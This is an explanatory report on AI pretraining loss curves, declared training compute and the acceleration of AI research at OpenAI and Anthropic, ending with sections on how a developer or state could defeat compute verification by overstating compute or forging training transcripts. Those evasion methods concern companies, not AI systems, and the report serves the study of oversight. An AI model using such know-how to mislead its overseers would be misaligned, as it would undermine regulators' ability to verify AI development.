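The losses below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column converts each loss into the probability the model typically gives to the correct next token.

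| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% |

The loss did not fall steadily. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-5.2 was barely better than GPT-4, which was almost three years older, and improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the data for METR. The first falls by about 0.022 a year. The second starts in February 2026 and falls by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. They excluded the newest point, an unreleased internal model.

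A Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), gives METR's range for this ratio as four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend. The range is wide partly because the early slope is close to zero, so a small change in it changes the ratio a lot. An early slope of 0.035 would make the recent fall 4.5 times as fast as the early one, and 0.015 would make it ten times as fast. A straight line also fits the early years poorly. The drop of 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 is larger than the first line's total fall over three years. OpenAI's loss dropped once, stayed almost flat for a long time and then dropped again.

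### Could the measurement have produced the bend?

OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published losses may not correct for this change. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it may split the same code into fewer tokens. Each token then covers more text and is harder to predict, which raises the loss per token even if the model is no worse. If the new tokenizer produced 5% fewer tokens, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would correspond to 0.859 with the old one. The change would have hidden an improvement of 0.045, about two years' worth at the slow rate. This could make the flat stretch look flatter than it was, but it could not explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again that year in a way that lowered the loss.

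The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the test sample is small. OpenAI tested every model on the same sample, so an unusually easy or difficult sample should affect them all similarly, and chance alone is unlikely to produce a sustained fall across successive models. Ord is more specifically worried that OpenAI tested on code. Developers now emphasise code more in training, so recent models might have improved more on this sample than on other text.

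Ivanov checked this in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, using 19 open-weight reasoning models with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured their base models' losses on web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture, using only text that appeared after the models' training data ended. The three sets of losses were strongly correlated, and the choice between them made little difference to the study's main result. This is some evidence against Ord's explanation, although it comes from other companies' models.

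But each of these mixtures combined three datasets, and losses on individual datasets did not always agree so closely. OpenAI's curve is based on a single dataset. To avoid relying on one source, Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built Paloma, a benchmark that measures loss separately on 546 kinds of English text and code, from Reddit communities to programming languages. An inspector who found the same bend across such a range could be much more confident that it was real.

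### Better methods or larger runs?

If the fall in 2026 was real, OpenAI might have discovered much better training methods, improved its data, or trained larger models for longer. Pachocki published no compute figures alongside the losses, so we cannot tell from the curve which explanation is right. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOP in place of dates.

gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues in *gw's Shortform* that the bend can be explained without a sudden discovery. On this account, OpenAI tried and failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary research all at once. By then it also had far more computing capacity than its earlier pretraining runs had used, and could devote it to a series of larger runs.

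The timing fits this account. A model code-named Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as the combined result of two years of research, dates from around March 2026, close to the February date in METR's fit. GPT-6.2 followed five or six months later, which is long enough for another very large run, since outsiders usually estimate that such runs take three to four months. gw does not claim that this account is definitely true, but considers it the hypothesis that any alternative has to improve on, and criticises METR's report for leaving it out.

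The corrected Chinchilla formula gives a rough idea of whether two years of ordinary research would be enough. Under that formula, ten times more compute removes about a third of the gap between a model's loss and the floor, the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. Nobody has published the floor for OpenAI's test code, but it must be below 0.68 if models are to reach the range where Pachocki expects new capabilities. The next table shows how much extra compute the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would require under several assumed floors. The last column allows for two years of ordinary pretraining progress at a factor of 2.8 a year, the estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues.

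| Assumed floor | Extra compute needed with unchanged methods | Still needed after two years of ordinary progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 5 times | none |
| 0.50 | 13 times | 1.6 times |
| 0.60 | 41 times | 5 times |
| 0.65 | 124 times | 16 times |

Two years of normal research and a run five times larger would be enough to explain the whole fall if the floor is 0.60 or lower. If the floor is 0.65, OpenAI would have needed a run 16 times larger, or a method better than the normal rate of progress would produce. These numbers are based on the assumption that loss on OpenAI's code improves with compute at the same rate as loss on Chinchilla's training text, which may be wrong.

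Even if the floor were known, the loss would not show how much of the gain came from more compute and how much from better methods. With a floor of 0.60, OpenAI could have used 41 times the compute with its old methods, the same compute with methods 41 times as efficient, or any combination that multiplies to 41. An inspector who also knew the pretraining compute of GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2 could separate the two contributions in a few minutes. The same problem applies to Anthropic, which has disclosed only a general upper limit on the compute used for most of its 2026 models.

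### Why did test scores not bend too?

Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own capability index shows a break in early 2026. METR had expected a sharp improvement in prediction to show up in test results, because it thinks loss is probably related to at least some aspects of intelligence.

In a research note on 5 December, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR proposed an explanation, which Techkoll summarises. Models differ both in how well they predict text and in how much they benefit from writing more tokens before they answer. Both capability indices let models write at length, so a model can score higher by using extra tokens better, even if its base model has hardly changed. The balance between these abilities has shifted over time in OpenAI's models. On this account, better use of tokens could have raised the scores while the loss was flat, and better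 pretraining could have become the main cause of the gains in 2026, keeping the scores rising at a similar rate throughout.

METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a type of publication that it reviews less thoroughly than its research reports. An inspector could test it by running OpenAI's successive models under the same tight output limit. If the hypothesis is right, scores under that limit should rise more slowly before 2026 and faster afterwards. Epoch AI points out that longer reasoning, heavier reinforcement learning and greater inference-time compute all arrived within a few months of each other in 2024, which makes their effects hard to separate using past scores.

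In a late-2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), nostalgebraist argues that the 2024 acceleration in the Epoch Capabilities Index came from OpenAI's models alone. Anthropic's models also began improving about twice as fast, but only in late 2025. Many people credited this to AI agents that help with research. nostalgebraist suspects instead that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did.

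| Developer | Capability scores began to rise faster | Pretraining loss began to fall faster |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | early 2026 |
| Anthropic | late 2025 | 2026, less clearly |

The last entry comes from METR's update after Anthropic published its own losses. According to Techkoll, METR thinks the change is less obvious at Anthropic partly because its loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's had been fairly flat.

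Pretraining loss is a better measure than test scores for detecting a hidden pretraining method, but a worse one for detecting an advance like o1. An inspector who tracked only loss would have seen little happening at OpenAI in 2024 and 2025, when reinforcement learning was transforming its models, but the trend in test scores alone would not have revealed the change in pretraining in 2026.

To estimate how much progress loss leaves out, Ivanov used base-model loss and release date to predict the 19 open-weight systems' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The model accounted for 90% of the variation. Among systems with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of their progress would not have shown up in loss. With k = 0.168, a rise of 6.9 points a year is equivalent to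 about a 5.6-fold annual increase in compute. Ivanov is unsure whether the same is true of leading closed models.

### A limit based on loss

Pachocki also wanted to use loss to restrain AI development. Under the proposal for "common limits", developers would commit not to cross a level based on perplexity and other measurements until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. They would agree beforehand on a concrete milestone, such as finding a successor to the tools that monitor a model's written reasoning. Once they reached it, they could move on to the next limit.

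Unlike a cap on compute, such a limit would still restrain the base models of a developer with a secret training method, because it applies to the result, whatever method produced it.

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He included the company's loss curve, from the first Claude to its latest internal models, but argued that basing a limit on loss has three drawbacks. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, summarises them. Loss doesn't measure the gains from reinforcement learning, as with GPT-4o and o3. Developers can change the number by altering how they organise training or format the evaluation. A limit on loss would also push them to rely more on reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

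The first and last objections apply to any rule that covers pretraining alone. Ivanov calculates that a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, if the results for open-weight models hold elsewhere, and adds that this might still be worthwhile. That estimate could be too optimistic, because developers who could no longer improve their base models would probably put more effort into everything else.

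There is more dispute about whether developers could easily manipulate their losses. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its loss is infinite on any text containing a Z, yet it could be arbitrarily capable. In the comments on *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) concedes that deliberate sabotage on a given dataset would be trivial, but still thinks a base model's loss is harder to game than most other plausible measures.

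Research would also continue under a limit. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that laboratories could use the waiting period to find better ways to train. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, objects that algorithmic progress would keep accumulating, and would prefer caps on compute or delays before companies deploy new models. This is the most important objection for someone looking for hidden methods. A developer that had stopped at the limit might learn to reach it with half, then a tenth, of the original compute, while its published loss stayed the same. The advance would be visible only if the developer kept training new models up to the limit and declared the compute for each one.

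According to oaoage, Anthropic would rather track several measures together, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic also plans to share data with OpenAI and others.

### What a fair comparison would take

For now, as Faisal reports, only the shapes of OpenAI's and Anthropic's curves are comparable, not their heights.

Correcting for tokenizers is the easiest part. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token and would make them look closer to any fixed limit. Several OpenAI employees answered that this is not hard to adjust for. The tester divides the total loss by the length of the text:

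loss per character = loss per token × number of tokens / number of characters

Suppose one model splits a text of 1,000 characters into 250 tokens and has a loss of 0.80 per token, while another splits it into 325 tokens and has a loss of 0.65 per token. The first model predicts the text slightly better, with a loss per character of 0.200 against 0.211 for the second, even though its loss per token is much higher.

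The inspector also has to test both models on the same text. It should cover many subjects, since Lourie and colleagues found that switching from web text to code could reverse a comparison. It should be newer than the models' training data, and the inspector has to keep it secret, because a developer that obtained it could train on it. Keeping it secret is hard if the test runs on the developer's own computers, so the inspector would have to either run the model elsewhere or write a new text for each inspection. A new text may be easier or harder to predict than the last one, so the inspector would have to rerun the reference models on each new text.

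To measure pretraining loss, testers need the base model, because they have to see the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. A chat service that returns only finished answers doesn't provide these probabilities, and post-training changes them, so testers can't use the finished model instead. A developer may consider its unreleased base model one of its most valuable secrets, so it might prefer to run the calculation under supervision and share only the result.

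The compute declaration has to cover pretraining alone. If half of a declared 2 × 10^25 FLOP was used for reinforcement learning, the pretraining loss predicted from the full figure would be too low, and a secret method that doubled the efficiency of pretraining could go undetected.

Even with all of this in place, a large advance would change the loss only slightly. In the earlier Chinchilla example, a method that made training six times as efficient would reduce the loss of the model trained with 10^25 FLOP by 0.026, or 1.3%. That is less than the variation of up to 3.5% that Choshen and colleagues reported between repeated runs of the same training. An inspector would want to know how large this variation is at the declared model's scale, but few developers would pay for a second run of that size to measure it.

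## What happened when outsiders compared real models with their stated compute?

No regulator seems to have run the full comparison on a declared model yet. Outsiders have tried parts of it since late 2024, first on a Chinese model whose stated compute looked too small, and later on American models whose developer had stated no figure.

### DeepSeek-V3, December 2024

DeepSeek's technical report for its V3 model gave most of the numbers an inspector would ask for. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token. DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, using about 2.66 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips. The usual formula gives:

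6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The chip hours allow a second check. An H800 can perform about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision, so 2.66 million hours would allow at most 9.6 × 10^24 operations. DeepSeek would have needed to use about 34% of that capacity, which is normal. It did much of the arithmetic at 8-bit precision, where the chip's peak speed is twice as high, and utilisation measured against that peak is 17%. The two calculations agree, but DeepSeek supplied the inputs for both.

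V3 performed about as well as models trained with far more compute. According to the same technical report, it scored 88.5% on MMLU and 75.9% on MMLU-Pro, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored 88.6% and 73.3%. Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train its model, more than 11 times as much as V3 required.

Llama 3.1 405B was five months older. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, five months account for a factor of 2.1, leaving a gap of about 5.5 times. Under the earlier error budget, that gap is 1.2 standard deviations, and about one in eight models with honestly declared compute would show a gap at least as large. Llama 3.1 405B may also have been unusually inefficient, which would explain part of the gap.

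Many people found DeepSeek's stated compute hard to believe, mostly because of the price. DeepSeek put the cost of training at $5.6 million, assuming $2 per chip hour, and said that this excluded earlier research and experiments. Much of the press coverage omitted that caveat. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, said in January 2025 that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100 chips, which American export rules barred it from buying. OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen evidence of distillation from its own models.

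Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in an essay that month that V3 needed no special explanation. He estimated that the cost of reaching a given capability was falling about fourfold a year. The American models used for comparison were roughly a year old, and he judged V3 to be worse than them by about a factor of two in compute. Multiplying the two factors, a model that cost an eighth as much would be on the trend. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, and $45 million is eight times DeepSeek's figure. Amodei had an interest in the question, as a competitor and as a supporter of export controls, but the rate of progress he assumed is lower than several later estimates. His argument is weaker because it compares costs. 8-bit arithmetic makes each operation cheaper without reducing the number of operations, so V3 could look better on cost than on FLOP.

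DeepSeek also published its methods. The mixture-of-experts design reduced the operation count the most, since each token uses only about one parameter in eighteen. DeepSeek trained the model to predict more than one token ahead, which lets a model learn more from the same text. A new form of attention (the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones) mainly saved memory when people used the finished model. An inspector who allows for ordinary progress can't also subtract the value of these methods, because the allowance already includes the spread of designs like this one.

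DeepSeek's declared compute for V3 has held up fairly well. Anyone can download the model and confirm its parameter counts, but nobody outside DeepSeek can count the training tokens. In July 2025 another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K2, which has a similar design. Its stated 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens imply 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than V3, and Kimi K2 scored higher. Moonshot's figures are also self-reported, but they make a hidden run ten times the declared size less necessary to explain V3's performance. Owning many more chips would not by itself contradict DeepSeek's account, which covers a single run of under two months on 2,048 chips. There seems to be no public evidence of a larger run behind V3.

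Distillation's contribution to V3 is only partly known. DeepSeek wrote in its report that it used reasoning examples from its own R1 models in V3's post-training. When *Nature* published a paper on R1 in 2025, DeepSeek acknowledged that the web pages in V3's pretraining data contained many answers written by OpenAI models, but denied adding such text on purpose. Some of V3's ability therefore probably came from compute that OpenAI had paid for, though nobody has published an estimate of how much.

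### Anthropic's disclosure, December 2026

Outsiders erred in the other direction with Anthropic. The company had not published its models' training compute, and outside estimates were usually too high. Its disclosure of 4 December 2026 put most of that year's Claude models below 10^26 FLOP. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, reports McCandlish's clarification that the totals include reinforcement learning, so leaving out post-training does not explain the low figures.

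Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on LessWrong, had published one of the more detailed estimates, about 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the Claude Opus 4 models. Without any data from the training runs, Nesov worked partly from what Anthropic charges. Prices and a plausible profit margin suggest what it costs to produce a token. If the chips run at 60% to 70% of capacity, that cost points to a model with about 650 billion active parameters. Nesov then assumed that Anthropic had trained on 120 tokens per active parameter, or 78 trillion in all:

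6 × 650 billion × 78 trillion ≈ 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP

After the disclosure, Nesov changed the assumptions. If the chips run at only about 40% of capacity, each token takes up more chip time, so the same cost implies a smaller model, perhaps 450 billion active parameters. Nesov also halved the ratio to 60 tokens per parameter:

6 × 450 billion × 27 trillion ≈ 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP

The new total is a quarter of the old one, although neither the model nor its price had changed. Both sets of assumptions are reasonable, and only Anthropic's statement gave Nesov a reason to prefer the second.

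Anthropic had corrected an estimate like this before. It told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not count as a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Mollick then added this information to an article in a note (quoted in Willison, 2025).

These estimates tend to hide algorithmic advances, because an outsider who has no declaration has to assume that the developer trains in roughly the normal way, with a normal number of tokens for the size of the model. If the developer has found a more efficient method, the outsider will attribute the model's strength to a large training run instead. Suppose an Opus model took 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP and scored exactly what the reference curve predicts for 3.0 × 10^26. An inspector using Nesov's first estimate would find a residual of zero. With the true figure, the residual would be 0.24 points and the model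 would look 4.2 times as efficient as expected.

That is one standard deviation on the earlier error budget, so even an accurate declaration would have produced only a weak flag.

Kaplan attributes the low totals to better methods. 机器之心 reports that he thinks algorithmic progress has come to dominate capability growth. He thinks a developer might stay at the frontier indefinitely without a run above 10^26 FLOP, if it still had a lot of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors but concedes that it can't see their figures.

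There are other ways to read the disclosure. It covers "most" of the models, and Nesov points out that the largest ones, such as Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, could still have taken more than 10^26 FLOP. Some of the smaller models may have learned from the larger ones, as Nesov suspects of Opus 4.8, in which case a per-model total would leave out most of the relevant compute. Nesov also had to guess whether Anthropic trained at 8-bit or 16-bit precision. Both kinds of operation count equally toward a limit stated in FLOP, although chips can perform 8-bit operations at least twice as fast.

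Anthropic has not given a figure for any single model, and no outsider has published a check of the general statement. The company has some reason not to understate its compute. As IT之家 reports, it has argued since June 2026 for lowering the regulatory threshold for large developers to 10^25 FLOP, and McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals. But it also has a reason to understate its compute, because a reputation for efficiency is good for business.

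The disclosure also changed people's views of treaties. One proposal, known as Plan A, would have developers publish their algorithmic advances. It assumes that inspectors would be watching every computing cluster large enough to exploit them. backslashN worries that unmonitored clusters may soon be large enough, if they aren't already. Nesov is less alarmed. If Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and newer methods are worth a factor of three, a rival with those methods would still need 10^26 FLOP to match it. That is a large run to hide, but both inputs to the calculation are guesses of the kind that Anthropic had just shown to be unreliable.

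### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 without stating its training compute. Nine days later, the company's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the trend on Anthropic's internal capability index. The trend rises 13.6 points a year, so Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of it.

The trend runs over time and doesn't account for compute, so a model can be far above the line because its developer did a bigger run. If a point on this index corresponds to the same multiple of compute as it did between GPT-4o and o3, 5.8 points correspond to about 3.2 times as much compute. Anthropic could then have produced the whole jump with old methods by using about three times the compute that the trend would have implied for that date.

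Outsiders had reason to think Anthropic had done something like that. A commenter on *my picture of the present in ai* used the memory of the Google chips the model would probably run on to estimate its size at about 10 trillion total parameters, with perhaps 800 billion active. Extending the historical growth in training compute gave about 10^27 FLOP for a leading model at that time. Both estimates have the same weakness as Nesov's, because they assume that Anthropic builds models about as large as its hardware and the industry trend allow.

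Anthropic credited human research for the jump and did not disclose the details. A third possibility was that its AI systems had sped up the research. In an informal survey, Anthropic's technical staff reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets this as a claim that the model was as valuable as having everyone work four times as fast, in meetings as well as in coding, and considers that claim very unlikely to be true.

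Opus 4.7 stayed close to the trend even though it came out a week after Mythos Preview. If Anthropic had found a method it could easily apply to every model, Opus 4.7, the smaller model, should have gained as well. This favours size as the explanation, although Anthropic may have started training Opus 4.7 before the method was ready. Mythos Preview's pretraining loss was also clearly lower than that of the 2025 Claude models for which Anthropic has published figures, so reinforcement learning can't have been the only cause. A larger run, better data and a better pretraining method all remain possible. The December disclosure doesn't settle the matter, because Mythos Preview may be one of the exceptions to "most".

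The size of the acceleration depended on where Anthropic split its trend, which was an arbitrary choice. With a split at Opus 4.5, progress was 1.86 times as fast afterwards as before, but with a split at Opus 4.6, released only two months before Mythos Preview, the ratio was 4.28. The later split leaves so few models after the break that Mythos Preview almost determines the slope by itself.

### METR at Anthropic, autumn 2026

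METR then tried to answer the question from inside Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

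*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report said AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." The private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private numbers that one of the main indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which readers could not have worked out from the public version.

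METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had since March 2024. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate draws partly on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could support a different explanation, in which capability jumped once with Mythos and otherwise rose at the old rate. The results from internal models make that explanation hard to maintain.

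When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggests this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the rise since then, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR also compared the gains with Anthropic's internal compute figures, as an inspector would want to do. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. That leaves better methods, better data and more intensive experimentation. METR could rule out larger training runs for the acceleration as a whole because it had the internal figures, whereas outsiders had been unable to do so for Mythos Preview.

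Because of Anthropic's redactions, the public has to take that conclusion largely on trust. METR kept the right to disclose when redactions affected its findings, and it lists the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. Full access to the data did not produce a clear answer either. METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about them.

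### How much of the acceleration came from AI?

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that about 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI systems doing research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) works out what that would require. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material.

Effective compute is the product of training compute and the efficiency of methods, so the two growth rates add on a logarithmic scale. Let c be the growth from training compute and m the growth from methods. If overall progress doubles while c stays the same, then:

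new growth from methods = 2 × (c + m) − c = c + 2m

If c and m were equal at first, methods now have to improve three times as fast, or 2.5 times as fast if c was half of m. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share in it. Finding better methods takes both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally and compute for experiments stays fixed, research labour has to increase by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find, which raises Cotra's estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain from using internal models, though Cotra regards all these numbers as very uncertain.

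Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that the supply of experimental compute probably did change. The argument uses a formula from Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI makes researchers four times as productive and compute for experiments stays the same, progress becomes 4^0.55, or 2.1, times as fast. But researchers with four times as many ideas to test are worth giving more compute. If Anthropic also quadruples the compute for experiments, progress becomes four times as fast, and labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Applied to METR's 80%, that split attributes 44% to AI and 36% to research compute.

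METR's finding about training compute doesn't answer this objection, because the compute used to test ideas is not part of any model's training run. Anthropic could afford more of it. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates for Epoch AI that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But that total includes the cost of serving customers. Fourfold annual growth in spending would also help explain steady progress rather than a sudden acceleration, unless research began to receive a larger share. Outsiders could test this if Anthropic published how it divided its compute in both periods.

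Part of the disagreement is about how to attribute the gain. If Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had made compute more useful, AI was in a sense responsible for both parts of the gain. The distinction still matters to an inspector, who can count the chips running experiments but not an AI system's contribution to an idea. Tadepalli draws the same conclusion and favours rules that restrict research compute.

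The other main reply is nostalgebraist's suggestion that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. A similar acceleration happened in 2024, when AI systems were contributing much less to research. Epoch AI finds that METR's time horizon began to rise 40% faster in October of that year, a few months after the bend in Epoch's own index, and links both changes to reasoning models. A late start at Anthropic would also help explain why the later acceleration looks smaller when other developers are included, since they would have sped up during METR's baseline period. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably influenced the first part of the later acceleration, in late 2025.

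Reinforcement learning can't explain everything that followed, because pretraining improved too. 机器之心 reported that the pretraining loss of Anthropic's best models fell from 0.250 to 0.225 between April and November 2026, almost as large a drop as between mid-2024 and April 2026. METR's finding makes it unlikely that larger training runs were the only cause.

### Where the deciding evidence came from

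In all of these disputes, outsiders could measure the released models' test scores themselves, and the arguments were mostly about how much compute had produced those scores. DeepSeek made its claims checkable by publishing its weights and methods, which allowed a competitor to build a similar model at a similar cost. Outsiders could not get even an approximate figure right for Anthropic until the company gave them an upper limit, and they still can't calculate a residual for any one Claude model.

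Compute used outside the final training run mattered just as much. DeepSeek's cost figure left out its experiments, and the dispute over METR's 80% figure depends on how much compute Anthropic spent on its own experiments. A declaration limited to training compute would not have settled either argument. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how they allocate compute. The company also plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

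## How could a developer or state defeat the comparison?

A developer or state can interfere with the declared compute, the capability score or the reference curve. The simplest way to conceal a better training method is to overstate compute. In the earlier example, a company declared 10^25 FLOP and its model looked six times as efficient as expected. If it had declared 6 × 10^25 FLOP, the curve would have predicted the score that testers measured, leaving no residual.

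A company would hide a method by overstating its compute, though doing so has no obvious benefit under the EU AI Act. Regulators mostly worry about understatement. Erben and colleagues name reporting too little compute and not reporting a model at all as the two main ways a company might evade the Act. Either could let a company avoid the duties that begin at 10^25 FLOP. But the comparison tends to expose under-reported compute, because it makes a model look more efficient than it is.

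### Declaring too much

A developer can escape notice by explaining away only part of its advantage. The table assumes a method that makes a model six times as efficient, the earlier error budget, and an inspector who flags any model that looks at least three times as efficient as expected.

| Declared compute, as a multiple of real compute | How efficient the model looks | Chance of a flag | Share of declared compute that the run never used |
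|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 times the expected level | 69% | none |
| 2 | 3 times | 50% | half |
| 3 | 2 times | 39% | two thirds |
| 6 | as expected | 22% | five sixths |

If this developer overstates its compute sixfold, the inspector flags it no more often than an honest developer with no advance. Outsiders created the same effect, without anyone lying, when they overestimated Anthropic's compute.

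Reporting thresholds discourage some companies from overstating their compute. A company that used 5 × 10^24 FLOP would have to declare 3 × 10^25 to hide a sixfold gain, which would subject it to the Act's extra duties. A company already above the threshold has those duties anyway, so the threshold doesn't discourage it from overstating.

European regulators can already compare chip-based and parameter-based estimates of the same training run's compute. Erben and colleagues would treat a more than tenfold difference as evidence of non-compliance, and suggest energy use as a further check. They acknowledge that this can't detect fraud, because the provider supplies the inputs. If a provider overstates its chip time and its training data consistently, the estimates will agree.

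The number of parameters is harder to fake, since anyone with access to the model can count them. A model with 289 billion parameters trained on 5.8 trillion tokens uses 10^25 FLOP. If its developer claimed six times as many tokens, the corrected Chinchilla formula would predict the same loss as for a balanced model trained with about 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP, because the model would be small for that much text. The false figure would therefore hide a factor of 4.3 and leave a factor of 1.4 unexplained.

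### Did the chips do the work?

Checking chip time makes overstating compute much more expensive. At 40% utilisation, H100 chips need about 7 million chip-hours to perform 10^25 operations. The developer can't claim to have performed 6 × 10^25 operations in the same time, because the chips would have had to run at 240% of their peak speed. It has to show that it used another 35 million chip-hours, five sixths of the declared run. At $2 an hour, the price DeepSeek assumed, those extra hours would cost about $70 million.

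A large company might have spent that many hours on something else, such as experiments or serving customers, and could attribute them to the training run. An inspector therefore has to account for all of the company's chip time, so that nobody can count the same hour twice. Baker and colleagues describe one way to do this:

chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

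The inspector compares the result with the total number of hours the chips were active, which electricity meters could record. Utilisation is the weak point, because it can range from below 1% to around 90% depending on the work and the hardware. If the inspector assumes too high a figure, an honest developer with inefficient software won't be able to explain all its hours, while too low a figure would let a developer use some of the hours for hidden work.

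Baker and colleagues worry about inflated declarations for another reason, which is that a chip supposedly busy with a padded run could be doing something else. They suggest looking for duplicated work and for computations that have no effect on the result, and consider the second harder to find. They would also check that the model improved during training as scaling laws predict. This check would do little to catch a developer that overstated every stage by the same factor, because the learning curve would keep the same shape.

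Dean and Larsen (*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, November 2026) propose that companies log all chip time and publish a breakdown, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check it, and misreporting would eventually carry legal liability. They argue that their basic method would not withstand a company determined to cheat, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. For a company with 100,000 H100s, that is 6,000 chips, which could perform 7.6 × 10^25 operations in a year at 40% utilisation, more than seven times the EU threshold.

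### Did the declared run produce the declared model?

Even a complete account of chip time doesn't show that the developer spent those hours training the model it submitted. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to check. At random moments, each chip would record a digital fingerprint of the part of the model in its memory. The developer would keep a transcript of the training run, containing the data, the settings and copies of the model saved at intervals. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and ask for the transcript behind each fingerprint. They would then rerun short segments on computers that both sides trust, and check that each segment, starting from one saved copy, approximately reproduces the next.

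If this worked, a developer could no longer just add five imaginary operations for every real one, but would need a false transcript that survived the reruns. Shavit warns that a determined cheat knows the true training history and might spend more on a forgery than the original run cost. When the proposal appeared, there was no known provably secure way to rule out such forgeries. Two years later, Baker and colleagues reported that researchers had done only limited experiments on the available defences.

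The transcript would also contain the training method, so inspectors who could read it would have little need to infer the method from a residual. Because developers are unlikely to let inspectors read it, Shavit would keep the transcript on an isolated computer system and show inspectors only whether it passed the tests.

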